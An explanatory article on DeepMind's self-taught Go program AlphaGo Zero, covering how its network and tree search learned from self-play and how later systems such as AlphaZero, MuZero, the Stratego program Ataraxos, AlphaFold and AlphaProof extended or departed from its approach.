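Gibney's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* appeared on 18 October 2017, the day DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by imitating strong human players, but AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) called it arguably the strongest Go player in history.

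### The results

After three days and 4.9 million training games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. DeepMind then trained a larger network from scratch for 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master, the program used in the secret online test, by 89 games to 11.

| Version | Elo rating |
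|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days | 4,308 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |

A gap of 200 points between two players' Elo ratings means the stronger one should win about 75 percent of the time. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above Master, which predicts 87 wins in 100 games, close to the 89 it actually won.

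AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 of them across many machines, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. These figures describe the hardware for playing a match, but Scientific American's *AI versus AI* gave four chips as the hardware for training. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the magazine that training the system on so few was remarkable. The magazine's figure is almost certainly a misunderstanding. The program took about 0.4 seconds per move in training, so a game of 200 moves lasted 80 seconds, and DeepMind had to run about 1,500 such games at once to fit 4.9 million into three days.

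The program's learning looks faster when measured in days than in games. It played 4.9 million games in the three days, and a person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, whereas AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. For any position, the network outputs a list **p**, which gives the probability of each move, and a value *v* between −1 and +1, which estimates whether the player to move will lose or win. Its input is the position of the stones now and over the previous seven turns, plus whose turn it is. The program needs the earlier positions because the rules forbid repeating one.

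Before each move in training, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 tries, using much the same selection rule as AlphaGo. It no longer plays games out to the end to judge a position, and relies on *v* instead. The search produces a second list of probabilities, **π**, based on how often it tried each move. Suppose that a position has three sensible moves:

| Move | Network's probability *p* | Tries in the search | Search probability *π* |
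|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,120 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 80 | 0.05 |

The network favoured A, perhaps because A resembles moves that usually work. But when the search followed the replies to A, it reached positions where the opponent could capture a large group. The value *v* was low in those positions, so A's average fell and the search used most of its tries on B.

The program picks its move according to **π** and continues until the game ends with a result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

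$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If *v* was 0.2 and the player lost, the error is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. Over many similar positions, this error is smallest when *v* equals the average result. If the player wins 60 percent of the time from such positions, that average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

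The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the search. In the example it is 1.09. Its lowest possible value is 0.75, which it would reach if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. Training therefore makes B more likely and A less likely. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant *c* (different from the one in the search rule). It keeps the weights from growing large, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

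The network can therefore learn from the search, as AlphaGo had learned from human players. The search starts from the network's own guesses but usually finds better moves because it looks ahead. Once the network has learned to prefer B immediately, the next search can use its 1,600 tries to examine what happens after B. AlphaGo had used tree search only in matches, after training was over. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* explained that AlphaGo Zero instead stored the outcome of each search and learned from it.

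This also eased a problem with AlphaGo's self-play training, which made the program less likely to repeat any move from a game it lost, even the good ones. AlphaGo Zero can still become more likely to play a good move from a lost game if its search favoured that move.

The network learns from moves recommended by a search that relies on the network's own *v*, so a wrong *v* could in principle teach it wrong moves. The result *z* corrects such errors because the rules of Go, not the network, determine it. DeepMind also added random noise to the network's probabilities so that the program would try unusual moves, and had each new network play 400 games against the best one so far before replacing it. But *z* can correct only misjudgments that affect games the program plays, which may be why KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones survived so much training.

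### What the human games were worth

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero grabbed stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of keeping groups alive and building territory. Without ever seeing a human game, it also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred a new variation of one of them. Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson, quoted in the American Go Association's *Self-taught AlphaGo Zero bests all previous versions in record time* (2017), wrote that its openings and endgames had "converged on ours", which people had worked out over centuries.

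DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, using nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games. At first this network played better than AlphaGo Zero, and it was better at predicting experts' moves. After about a day, AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player.

*Google’s New AlphaGo Breakthrough Could Take Algorithms Where No Humans Have Gone* (Meyer, 2017) quotes the paper's argument that human data "may impose a ceiling" on a program's performance. The comparison supports this for a network that only imitates human play. AlphaGo Master, however, started from human games and then improved by self-play. It was rated 550 points above the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it only after DeepMind had trained a larger network for weeks. Master also used features of the board that its programmers had designed by hand. The results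 show that a program can do without human games, but they are much weaker evidence that those games had held Master back.

### What DeepMind still supplied

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but DeepMind gave it the rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished board. It could therefore still work out exactly what position a move would lead to and who had won, two of the advantages that games have over most other tasks. The researchers also chose a type of network that works well on images, which suits a game played on a grid.

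Etzioni thought these conditions limited the method. He told Scientific American that it would not work for language or robotics, which have no clear objective, and that it would be a mistake to think DeepMind had learned something general about intelligence. Others made similar points in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms at Berkeley, said that all the successes came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulator can teach a robot arm basic movements, but it misses the details of touching a surface, so the arm still needs real practice to screw on a bottle cap. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington said that goals can be hard to state. A self-driving car has to arrive promptly, obey the law and protect human life, and someone must decide how much each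 counts.

### From Go to chess, Atari and Stratego

DeepMind had claimed that the method was more general than its predecessors, and AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, provided early evidence by using almost the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. VentureBeat reported that AlphaZero won 61 percent of its games against AlphaGo Zero and 91.2 percent against the shogi champion program Elmo. It also beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero evaluated only 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

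Hassabis writes in his 2026 retrospective that AlphaZero taught itself to master "any" two-player game without hidden information. DeepMind had shown this for three games, training a new network for each. He adds that chess took a matter of hours, but DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the games. In his textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) describes the progress from earlier game programs to self-play more modestly, as a move from narrow intelligence towards "somewhat more general intelligence".

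MuZero (2019) could search without being given the rules. Its network turns the board, or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each move it considers, it predicts the next hidden state, and from that the likely next moves and the value. Training improves only the predictions that matter for choosing a move, so the hidden state does not have to resemble a board. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the program was still superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and it outperformed earlier programs on Atari video games.

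Yoshua Bengio had told Quanta that there was a "huge difference" between a perfect model of the world and one that a program has to learn, especially when the world is complex. MuZero partly answers him, because its learned model was good enough for Atari. However, it still had to practise in the actual games, where losing did no harm.

In Go and chess, both players can see the whole board. Noam Brown, who had helped build a superhuman poker program, told Quanta that most real strategic situations involve hidden information, and that researchers had neglected this. Hidden information makes self-play harder because the value of a move can depend on how often a player makes it. For example, a bluff stops working once the opponent expects it. Rock-paper-scissors has the same difficulty because the players choose at the same time. A program that learns to beat its own last move will go from rock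 to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving.

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible ways, whereas an opponent in Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego from scratch by self-play. To keep it from cycling through the same strategies, they let it change its strategy a lot early in training and only slightly later. They also trained a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples several plausible arrangements, plays out its options in each and favours the options that did best. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

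*Nature* published the result in September 2026. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) quotes a report that Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself and needed 16 graphics processors for a week, plus four more for four days to train the second network. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, used 1,024 specialised chips for two to three months and was weaker. Self-play now needs little hardware in other games too. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game with hidden information, trained in seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

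These programs largely answer Brown's objection, but not Finn's. Zewe (2026), in the MIT news story *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, suggests that the Stratego methods could help with business negotiations and cybersecurity. Sokota and colleagues more cautiously limit the promise to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". Their simulator runs millions of moves per second. It is hard to see how anyone would build such a simulator for a business negotiation, where the other side may walk out over something that happened last year.

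### Proteins, energy and materials

Silver and Hassabis hoped in 2017 that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy consumption and the search for new materials. Hassabis told the BBC that the method was good enough to make "real progress on some real problems", though DeepMind was still a long way from full AI.

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and there are far too many possible shapes to check. In 2018 Quanta described how a program might treat folding as a game. People already played Foldit, an online game that scores structures for stability, and a program could practise by trying to beat its own best score.

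AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting these shapes, succeeded in 2020 by learning largely from protein structures that scientists had already determined in the laboratory. This is supervised learning, the stage that AlphaGo Zero had dropped. Hassabis nevertheless puts AlphaFold 2 first among the scientific results that followed from AlphaGo. More than three million researchers use its database, and he and John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for the program in 2024.

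In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, writes that AlphaFold does not seem to take its ideas from AlphaGo, despite the similar name. Dean is right about the method. Hassabis's account makes more sense as a history of DeepMind's ambitions, since success at Go persuaded him that the company was ready for scientific problems.

There are fewer results to report for the other two hopes. Hassabis mentions work on fusion energy and tests that apply AlphaEvolve, a program that searches for better computer code, to running data centres. He names no new material, and he thinks limitless clean energy will require more general AI systems. Dean does not count AlphaEvolve as a descendant of AlphaGo either.

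The descendants Dean recognises have mostly brought modest gains. MuZero's method improved video compression at YouTube and memory use on chips by about 4 percent each. More specialised programs improved results on problems such as chip layout and sorting by 5 to 30 percent. Savings of this size are valuable to a company like Google, but they are not the revolutionary breakthroughs of the 2017 announcement. They also fit the doubts of 2018, because a computer can quickly test and score a compressed video or a sorting program.

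### Mathematics and language models

Mathematics resembles Go more closely than biology does if the program writes its proofs in a formal language. Each step is then either allowed or not, and a proof checker can decide whether the proof is complete. DeepMind's AlphaProof finds such proofs by combining language models with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design, and Dean's list matches his on this point. Unlike Go, proving theorems involves no opponent who improves along with the program, so someone has to supply problems of suitable difficulty.

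DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, came closer to AlphaGo Zero in another respect, because it learned to reason through problems by reinforcement learning, without imitating people's worked solutions. But DeepSeek started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network started with random weights.

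Etzioni's doubt about language therefore still applies to learning from nothing, although reinforcement learning has become very useful for models already trained on human text. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, as The Quantum Insider (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The proof checker Lean has certified the result, so the success is as clear as a win at Go. The research system that found the proof ran on a model from Anthropic, whose models, like DeepSeek's, learn from human text first.
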